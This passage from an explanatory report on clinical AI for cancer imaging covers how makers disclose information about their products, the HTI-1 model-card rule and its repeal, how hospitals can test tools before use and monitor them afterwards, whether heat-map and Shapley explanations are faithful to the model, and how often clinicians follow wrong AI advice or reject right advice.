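The public record for one of the Japanese products, which marks nodules on lung CT scans, shows how useful fuller disclosure can be. It gives separate results for four brands of scanner. Sensitivity varied little, from 65% to 69%, but the product made 1.3 false marks per patient on Canon scanners and 2.9 on Siemens scanners. A hospital with Siemens scanners would therefore know that its radiologists can expect more than twice as many false marks as they would with Canon scanners.

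For Europe, Cano Abadía and Goisauf cite work by Fehr and colleagues on radiology products with a CE mark, which a maker needs to sell a device in the European Union. Fehr's team scored the public documentation of 14 products on 55 questions. The median score was 29% of the possible points, and scores ranged from 6% to 61%. The documentation often lacked information about training data and limits on use.

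### Checklists and principles

A buyer could look for the missing details in medical journals, but Lin and colleagues found no peer-reviewed paper for 60.6% of the devices. Where a paper exists, its quality depends partly on reporting standards, which are checklists of what authors should include. Four are especially relevant to cancer imaging:

- TRIPOD+AI, with 27 items, covers any study that develops or tests a prediction model. It asks for the source of the patients, the definition of the outcome, and calibration as well as AUC.
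- CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging in general, including how the researchers established the reference standard.
- CLEAR, with 58 items, is specific to radiomics and asks for details such as scanner settings and how the researchers drew the outlines.
- METRICS, also for radiomics, scores the quality of the methods on 30 weighted items. The other three mainly ask whether the authors reported something, so a badly designed study can satisfy them by describing its flaws honestly.

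Authors have to follow these checklists only if their journal requires it. The checklists cover papers rather than the products hospitals buy, and a paper may describe a version of the software that the maker no longer sells.

In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency issued joint guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under the principles, which are not binding, makers should work out who needs information (clinicians, patients, buyers), what each group needs and when, and should communicate known biases, failures and gaps in the evidence.

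### The rise and fall of a federal label

A model card is a short description of an AI model, in a standard format, for people who did not build it. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) developed a hospital version called "Model Facts" and first used it for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, federal regulators cited Model Facts several times when they wrote their own requirement.

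That requirement was part of HTI-1, a rule from ONC (2024), the US government office that runs the certification programme for electronic health record software. From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included the tool's developer and funder, intended use and population, training data, validation and performance, known risks, and maintenance plans. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds out-of-scope uses. The information had to be in plain language and available on screen or through a link.

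HTI-1 covered most of what a hospital needs to know, but it applied to tools that came with the record software. Ruth's recurrence tool comes from a separate maker and runs on the radiology department's systems, so the rule probably would not have covered it. Hospitals could still use its list of 31 attributes for other tools. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a hospital governance handbook, makes those attributes a condition for accepting any clinical AI tool from a vendor.

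On October 26, 2026, ONC finalised a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The rule removes the federal requirements that source attributes be displayed and that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

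ONC's reasons for the change were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance was costly, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. In a passage of the proposal that Healthcare Dive quotes, ONC also said there was no public evidence that the cards had improved care, for instance by driving out untested algorithms.

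Most public commenters opposed the removal. Some pointed out that a model card's main readers are a hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams, so whether clinicians open it at the bedside is a poor measure of its value. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) argued that the cards help reveal biased tools by describing the patients in the training data.

The lack of evidence is a weak argument for removing the requirement. It had been in force for about a year when ONC proposed to end it, and a hospital that turned down a poor tool because of its card would have had no reason to publish its decision. But supporters of the cards cannot point to a study in which disclosure led hospitals to choose better tools. The projected saving of $1.55 billion doesn't settle the question either, because it is for the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification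 criteria and revises seven more.

### Why makers hold back

Makers have reasons for disclosing little. Training data and design choices are expensive to produce, and a rival could copy them. Patient records are confidential. Documentation takes work and has to be redone with each update. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that developers of health record software had long worried about the transparency rules' workload and tight deadlines.

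Makers can also argue that published figures mislead buyers. Suppose one company tests its mammography software on small, faint cancers and reports a sensitivity of 80%, while another tests on large, obvious ones and reports 92%. Buyers will prefer the second product, even though the first may be better. A company that tests its product on difficult cases and publishes the results is also at a disadvantage against one that does neither.

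Makers withhold much more than trade secrecy justifies. To judge a tool, a hospital needs to know how many patients were in the test, where they came from and how the tool performed in each group. It does not need the source code or network weights, and a rival could not rebuild the product from the test information. Makers can summarise a test population without identifying anyone in it, and can share more sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement. In the European scores, the most open of the 14 products disclosed about ten times as much as the least open, which suggests that a maker can be open and still sell its product.

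There is a stronger case for keeping the model itself secret, but doing so also makes the tool harder for outsiders to check. A re-analysis like the one by Welch and colleagues depends on published features and data, and with a commercial product outsiders may have only the scores.

More disclosure only partly solves the problem of misleading comparisons. A hospital can see that two products were tested on different populations and still not know how each would have done on the other's patients. To find out, it has to run both products on the same scans.

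### Testing a tool before use

A hospital can test a tool on old scans from patients whose outcomes it already knows. It can also run the tool on current patients in "shadow mode", where it produces scores that clinicians don't see. Shadow mode takes longer than testing on old scans, but it shows how the tool performs with the hospital's current scanners and with the incomplete or badly positioned images that researchers tend to leave out.

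The best-known warning about skipping this step comes from outside cancer care. American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model widely when researchers checked it against patients' records. They found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients (cited in Abulibdeh et al.).

To test a detection tool usefully, a hospital needs enough patients with the disease. If the tool finds 90% of 100 cancers, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. With 30 cancers it is about 11 points, too wide to tell a very good tool from a mediocre one. If six in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, the hospital needs nearly 17,000 consecutive mammograms to collect 100 cases. Picking 100 known cancers from the archive and adding healthy women for comparison is far quicker, but a larger share of the tool's alarms will be false in the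 clinic than in this test, because cancer is much rarer there.

The hospital should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results, because a team that has spent months installing a product will find reasons to accept disappointing results. It should also look separately at groups that the maker's study left out. The hospital can do a simple check of Ruth's tool without access to trade secrets, by running it on past patients and comparing the scores with the tumour sizes it has already measured. If the scores and sizes rise and fall together almost perfectly, the score adds little to what the tumour board already knows.

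### Watching it afterwards

A tool that passes can still get worse when the hospital changes a scanner or the maker changes the software. Lin and colleagues found that makers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices 113 times in all, and three-quarters of the recalls concerned software. The faults included flipped images, wrong radiation doses and a program that could bring up another patient's scan when a doctor compared two scans. A separate analysis of 950 devices, which Abulibdeh and colleagues cite, linked 6% to recalls, and nearly half of those recalls came within a year of clearance. A hospital that buys a new product is therefore using it when faults are most likely to be found.

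Some changes are visible within days. Suppose mammography software usually flags 10% of examinations, and the hospital performs 1,000 a week. The weekly figure would vary between about 8% and 12% by chance alone. If it jumps to 14% in the week after a scanner update, something has probably gone wrong, and the hospital can investigate without waiting to learn who had cancer. In the same way, it can track image quality and the share of outputs that clinicians reject.

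Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts, ask for them again at every update, and record each time a clinician overrides the tool. Its example of what such records reveal comes from insurance. In a Medicare pilot in Texas, AI approved 62% of treatment requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review.

Large cancer centres have statisticians who can do this work, but a small hospital may not. For some tools, a small hospital will also never have enough patients. If 30 women at Ruth's hospital receive a score near 20% in one year, and three of them relapse within ten years, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 27%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the tool overstates the risk. If ten similar hospitals pooled their results, they would have data on 300 women. If 30 of those women relapsed, the true rate would lie between about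 7% and 14%, and all ten hospitals would know that a score of 20% was too high.

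## Do explanations of a single result help a clinician judge it?

Ruth's oncologist can learn from a tool's test record how often its scores are right, but not whether its score of 20% is right for Ruth. Researchers have tried to address this by explaining individual results. Most of their methods are post-hoc, meaning a separate calculation produces the explanation after the model has given its score. The alternative is to build a model simple enough for a person to follow.

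### What the common methods show

Heat maps, also called saliency maps, colour the most influential parts of an image. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Thirty-seven used heat maps or other methods that score the importance of parts of the input. The simplest maps measure how much the network's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Another kind, called occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

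Grad-CAM, the most common method in the review, uses the last convolutional layer of the network. This layer produces a stack of coarse grids, A₁, A₂ and so on, each recording where in the image one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight w, which is the average effect on the score of strengthening that pattern, and then combines the grids:

heat map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + …)

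The program stretches the result over the original image. If the grid is seven cells across and the image covers 18 centimetres, each cell is about 26 millimetres wide, which is larger than Ruth's tumour.

A heat map shows where the network responded, but not why that region led it to predict cancer. If the bright area lies over Ruth's tumour, the network may have responded to the tumour's ragged edge, its size, or a metal clip left by the biopsy. A heat map for a recurrence score is even harder to judge, because nobody can say which part of an MRI should light up to indicate a future relapse.

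Radiomics features have names, so an explanation can list them. Shapley values divide the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction among the features. The program adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose the average risk is 12% and Ruth's is 20%, and the model uses only tumour volume and a texture feature. With either feature alone, the prediction would be 19%. Whichever feature comes first adds 7 percentage points and the other adds 1, so each gets a Shapley value of 4 points.

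The arithmetic is correct, but it could mislead the tumour board. The two features behave this way because they carry nearly the same information, as volume and texture did in the signature that Welch and colleagues re-analysed. The board would see two reasons for concern when there is only one. Shapley values also describe the model rather than the disease, so a feature that reflects the hospital's scanner can get a large value.

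Example-based methods explain a result by showing similar images from other patients. A tool might find the 50 past patients whose scans most resemble Ruth's and report that ten relapsed. An oncologist can easily understand that, and can check whether those women had similar tumours and treatment. But the matches depend on the software's measure of similarity, which may rely on something irrelevant. A related method, the counterfactual, alters the patient's own image just enough to change the prediction. This shows what would change the model's output, but the same change in the patient might not affect her outcome.

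Some models, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features, can be read directly and need no separate explanation. For images, developers can use a concept bottleneck, in which a network first scores features that doctors already use, such as the characteristics of a mole, and then calculates the diagnosis from those scores. Clinicians can see how the scores lead to the diagnosis, but not how the network recognised each feature.

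### Does the map match the network?

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what influenced the model's output. A heatmap that covers the tumour looks plausible to a radiologist, even if the output depended on something else.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used two tests to check whether heat maps reflect what a network has learned. In the first, they erased a trained network's learning by replacing its weights with random numbers, then drew the maps again. In the second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of the properly trained one. A faithful map should change a great deal in both tests, and Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps did. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps when the weights were random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge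 detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of test images may explain some of these failures.

Radiology researchers then compared heat maps with doctors' markings, mostly on chest X-rays. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods, and each failed at least one of their four criteria. For comparison, they averaged the marked areas from all the earlier pneumonia images into a single map and used it for every patient. This fixed map located pneumonia better than seven of the eight methods. XRAI, the exception, changed too little when the researchers randomised the network's weights, so its maps depended too little on what the network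 had learned. Guided Backpropagation passed the randomisation test this time, so a method's result in one setting may not hold in another.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, asked two radiologists to outline ten kinds of finding and a separate group of radiologists to do the same as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM, the best of the seven saliency methods tested, overlapped with the first pair's outlines 26.6% less than the benchmark group did. The shortfall was 76.2% for lung lesions, the category closest to cancer. Grad-CAM did better than the benchmark group on two of the ten findings.

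Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a poor match between a map and radiologists' markings may mean either that the method misrepresented the network or that the network used something outside the lesion. In the second case the map is accurate, and the hospital should worry about the network. Comparing maps with markings cannot distinguish these cases, so newer studies alter the image and measure how the prediction changes.

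Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested heat maps for a network that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They removed patches of the image one after another, starting with those the heat map ranked highest, and averaged the network's confidence over the removals. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall sharply early on, which gives a low average. They also removed patches in random order for comparison.

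| How they removed a patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted it black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Painted it white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Used the scan's lowest brightness | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Blocked it inside the network | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The heat maps did barely better than chance when the test used black patches, probably because the network had never seen such patches and reacted to them regardless of what they covered. The same maps did much better than chance when the researchers blocked patches inside the network instead. A maker could therefore get a good or bad fidelity result by choosing the test. The network classified only 57% of scans correctly, and the ranking of methods might differ for a more accurate network.

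The newest kind of tool takes an image and a question and answers in words. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 11 existing methods for showing which area of the image mattered to the answer, using six such models. To establish which area had mattered, they used software to erase a finding from the area that experts had marked, and kept only the cases where this reversed the model's answer while changes elsewhere in the image did not. None of the methods reliably found the area in these cases.

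The researchers measured overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area. The highest overlap for an existing method on any of the three datasets was 39%, and that method seems to have achieved it by marking nearly everything, so its boxes contained almost all of the right area but also a great deal outside it. When the researchers asked the models to point to their evidence, the overlap was between 2% and 8%. Models that wrote out their reasoning step by step also failed. A new method from the same team reached 54% on one dataset but only 15% on another, barely ahead of the best older method there.

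Some cancer studies also report encouraging results. In one brain tumour case in *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques*, Grad-CAM passed both kinds of test. Randomising the network's weights turned the map into noise, and covering the tenth of the image that the map marked brightest cut the network's confidence from 1.00 to about 0.35. In *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a pathologist reviewed heat maps for 87 prostate tissue slides and judged that two fast methods picked out the cancer patterns. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, which studied bowel growths that can turn into cancer, has the most useful finding for a clinician. In all four algorithms tested, the diagnosis was more accurate when the heat map covered more of the growth. A map that misses the growth may therefore be a reason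 to distrust the diagnosis.

Heat maps may be more useful to developers, who can look at hundreds of them for signs that a network relies on the wrong thing. *Bilateral-Asymmetry-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Breast Cancer Classification on Chest CT* recommends Grad-CAM for auditing a model and not for locating lesions. Developers can still miss a shortcut in an audit if nobody thought to look for it.

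### Accuracy and trust

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers need to compare doctors who see only the software's answer with doctors who see both the answer and the explanation. Comparing the second group with doctors working alone mixes the benefit of the explanation with the benefit of the answer.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dermatologists diagnose skin cancer more accurately when software explains its diagnosis. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. They first saw the images with only the software's diagnosis. Later they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation, which gave the supporting characteristics in dermatologists' own terms and showed the relevant region. Their average accuracy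 rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

That gain amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The dermatologists always saw the explanations in the second round, so some of the gain may come from having seen the images before, although the researchers cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly. An earlier study by the same group found no significant gain. In that study the software displayed every predicted characteristic, including doubtful ones, whereas the new version displayed only the most confident predictions.

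In another experiment, which Ud Din and colleagues rate among the most rigorous, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the software's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and when the explanations led neurosurgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

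Smaller studies often report larger benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. They had first read the same 912 images without the heatmaps, so a second look could account for part of the improvement. The 51 studies in the review had a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight of the studies to have a low risk of bias.

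Explanations raise trust more dependably than they raise accuracy. Of the 33 studies in the review that measured trust, 24 found an increase. More trust is useful only if it rises more for correct answers than for wrong ones. Only six of the review's studies tested safety directly, for instance by including cases that the software got wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

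In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) report a web experiment on breast cancer with 28 health professionals. High confidence scores from the software made them trust it more, but they relied on it too much and their accuracy fell. Ud Din and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment and report that accuracy was highest with the simplest display and fell when the software also showed its confidence and the tumour's location.

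Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so poor fidelity in a heat-map method cannot explain the result. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a similar result outside cancer care, for acute respiratory failure. The accuracy of 457 clinicians fell by 9.1 percentage points when they had biased software with explanations, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias.

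*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an exception, an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw heat maps with the software's predictions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the predictions. They were also more likely to follow the software when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

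The kind of explanation may account for some of the disagreement. Ud Din and colleagues think similar cases and medical concepts work better than heat maps, perhaps because they make doctors compare alternatives rather than just look at a coloured patch. In prostate MRI, ten radiologists found heat maps hard to interpret and of no clinical use, while seven radiologists in another study scored scans more accurately with concept-based explanations. In a study with 16 clinicians, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

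The evidence for explaining a result with examples is thin. The strongest study in favour of examples tested 118 non-experts and measured understanding, trust and satisfaction. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a contrary result from Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image in front of them than with typical examples.

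The reader's experience may matter too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations, some written by a language model, made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice. Experienced physicians resisted it better. In the melanoma study, however, how much the dermatologists gained did not depend on their years of experience.

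### Explanation or validation

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanations offer false hope, and recommended relying on thorough validation instead. An explanation may describe how a model reached its answer without giving any reason to think it is correct. The reader studies support their view of heat maps, which seem to increase doctors' trust without reliably helping them spot mistakes. But many products lack thorough validation. Even excellent validation measures accuracy across groups of patients, so a tool that is right for 90% of women like Ruth may still be wrong about her.

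Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, draws a different conclusion from the same weakness, that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. She points out that if a post-hoc explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. An explanation that doesn't match must be wrong in some cases, and the doctor can't tell which. Her argument is persuasive for radiomics, where a weighted sum of a few features may predict as well as a more complicated model. It is harder to apply to raw images, because simple, readable models often lack the capacity to handle them, as Borra and colleagues note.

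Chanda and colleagues' melanoma software partly answers that objection. It named the characteristics it found and was about as accurate as an ordinary network on images from an outside clinic (76.9% against 77.1%). But to reach that accuracy, the researchers had the network produce the diagnosis and the characteristics as separate outputs, so the named characteristics are not necessarily what led to the diagnosis. This is the problem Rudin wanted to avoid. There is also little evidence on whether readable models help doctors, since only four of the 51 studies in the review tested one.

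The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never required explanations of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and trials showed that it worked. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly hold that a reliable process can justify depending on its results even when nobody can follow each step. These arguments are a good answer to the claim that a doctor may never use a tool without understanding it.

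But the comparison with drugs also sets a high standard. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, and very few imaging tools have been through such a trial. A tool's output can also change with the scanner, while a tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital. And doctors can often see within weeks whether a drug is working for a particular patient and stop it if it isn't, but Ruth's oncologist will get no such feedback on the recurrence score.

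Others reply that reliability is not enough when doctor and software disagree. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens argue that a clinician who cannot see the reasons for an output has no rational way to resolve the conflict. Borra and colleagues add that clinicians cannot contest a recommendation they don't understand. Suppose Ruth's oncologist thinks 20% is too high for a small tumour that has not reached the lymph nodes. The software may have picked up something real in the scan, or it may have measured the wrong area, and the oncologist cannot tell which from the number alone. Clinicians do need reasons, but those who make this argument have little evidence that current explanations provide them. Some useful reasons also come from other information, such as the tumour outline or the characteristics of the patients in the maker's study.

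Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations as imperfect but useful. They point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that colleagues rely on those reasons anyway. That is true, though a human expert can answer further questions and is accountable for the advice. Hatherley and colleagues also accept that explanations can encourage overreliance, and want hospitals to combine them with reliability information, clinician training and continued monitoring.

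In Ruth's case, an explanation would be more useful for rejecting the score than for accepting it. If the heat map were brightest outside the breast, or the largest Shapley value belonged to a scanner setting, her oncologist would have good reason to set the score aside until someone had investigated. A heat map centred on the tumour would add little confidence, because a network that had learned only to measure tumour size could produce the same picture.

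## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

Clinicians who use a tool can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Under-reliance is giving correct advice too little weight. There is no general rate for either, because a hospital often learns only years later, if at all, whether the tool or the clinician was right. Researchers therefore test clinicians on cases with known answers, and the results depend heavily on the set-up. Most of these experiments test radiologists looking for existing disease. Researchers know much less about how a tumour board treats a prediction like Ruth's recurrence score.

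### When the software is wrong

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

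| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. A radiologist could choose the wrong category and still send the woman for the right test, so these figures are not rates of missed cancer. The table also compares good advice with bad advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice improving the radiologists' grading. The tool was also unusually likely to mislead them, because it was wrong in 12 of 40 cases straight after getting ten in a row right.

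In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then, at least six weeks later, with commercial software. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers fell from 71% (about ten of the 14) without the software to 39% (between five and six) with it.

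Eye-tracking cameras recorded a small change in how the readers searched. On the missed cancers, their gaze settled on a point 0.44 times a second with the software and 0.47 times without it. The readers may have thought there was less to look for when the software showed nothing.

The software's false alarms did not have the same effect. On 14 mammograms of healthy women that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% when reading alone to 39% with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these women. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did with the software, even though it had put three marks on the images. Those marks had scores of 10 to 35 out of 100, and the readers may have found such low scores reassuring.

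Both results could also be explained by readers being more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would have made them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The experiment also included far more cancers that the software had missed than routine screening would. If six in 1,000 screened women have cancer and the software misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist will meet such a case about once in 1,700 mammograms, whereas Taib's readers met one in about every four. Readers might overlook errors more easily when they are rare, because they have more reason to trust the software, but this experiment cannot show that.

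False alarms from AI mislead some readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study from outside cancer care, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. On scans with a false alarm, the share rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% for inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a pathology study in which a deep-learning assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

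In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with software. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less time on the rest of the breast, which is efficient when the cancer is in a marked area but means they may miss cancer elsewhere. Radiologists can miss large things outside their focus even without software. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and 83% failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

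### When the software is right

The largest experiment found that radiologists gave the software too little weight. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The task covered heart and lung abnormalities in general, so the evidence is not specific to cancer. Radiologists read some X-rays with no additional information, some with the software's estimated probability of each abnormality, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers took the average opinion of five specialist chest radiologists as the correct answer.

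The software agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the software's but were no more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the software did not use, did make their estimates more accurate.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. Their model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence can then simply be added together:

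final log-odds = b × (evidence from the software) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the software supplies new evidence that should multiply the odds by 16, to 4 to 1, or 80%. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist's estimate rises only to about 38%.

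If this were the only mistake, the software would still help, because radiologists would move in the right direction but not far enough. But they also treated the software's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and has good reason to think it harmless. If the software responds to the same shadow and gives a probability of 40%, the radiologist learns almost nothing new but becomes more worried anyway. The experiment's results fit this account, since predictions close to zero made radiologists more accurate and predictions in the middle of the range made them less accurate.

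So the same person can generally give a tool's advice too little weight and still be misled by it in a particular case, which makes the result easier to reconcile with the mammography experiments. The radiologists in the X-ray study were also better informed, since they knew how the software had performed in earlier tests and had seen 50 examples of its output.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed results from 140 radiologists in the same project. They measured error as the difference between a radiologist's probability and the specialists', in points from 0 to 100. On the simple question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the software's effect ranged from reducing one radiologist's error by 5.6 points to increasing another's by 8.9 points.

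Years of experience, skill, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance, so a hospital cannot assume that its least experienced or least accurate radiologists will benefit most. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. Using the same cases for both would have made weaker readers appear to gain more, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases will usually do better on a second attempt, with or without AI.

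The accuracy of the individual prediction mattered much more. When the software's error was below 20 points, the radiologists' own error fell by an average of 0.7 points. When it was above 80 points, their error rose by 16.8. The radiologists evidently could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. Predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount, which is the reverse of what Taib and colleagues found for mammograms. The two studies used different tasks and displays (a list of probabilities in one, marks on the image in the other), so a hospital should not assume that either pattern applies to its own product.

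There are signs of under-reliance in breast screening too. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and a program assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women, and radiologists then discussed the flagged cases and decided whom to recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results for women with only one flag:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
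|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% |

After discussion, the radiologists recalled 142 of every 1,000 cases flagged by a single radiologist and found about five cancers. They recalled 46 of every 1,000 cases flagged by the software alone and found about ten. They presumably recalled only the most suspicious of the software's cases, so further recalls would have found cancer less often. Even so, a group that judged both kinds of flag by the same standard would probably have recalled more of the software's cases and fewer of the single radiologist's. The article appeared before anyone knew how many of the dismissed flags were cancers.

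### Results from screening programmes

Despite these mistakes, breast screening programmes have found more cancers with AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that radiologists in the AI group of the MASAI trial detected 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that interval cancers were not much more common with AI, but it did not establish the 12% cut that headlines announced.

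A programme can find more cancers overall while its radiologists miss some that they would have found alone. Take 1,000 women with cancer and some invented detection rates:

| | Cancers | Found without software | Found with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks the cancer | 900 | 675 (75%) | 765 (85%) |
| Software misses the cancer | 100 | 60 (60%) | 35 (35%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 735 | 800 |

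Overall sensitivity rises from 73.5% to 80%, close to the rise in MASAI from 73.8% to 80.5%. The software's marks lead to 90 extra diagnoses, but automation bias leads clinicians to miss 25 cancers they would otherwise have found. The programme is better with the software, but those 25 women are worse off, which the overall figure doesn't show.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI software. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher when at least one radiologist used the software (6.7 per 1,000 women) than when neither did (5.7 per 1,000). The recall rate was about the same.

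More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and might never have harmed the woman. The 7.8% increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. PRAIM was not a randomised trial, and some radiologists used the software mainly for mammograms that it had already labelled as normal and switched to their usual program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust their analysis for this.

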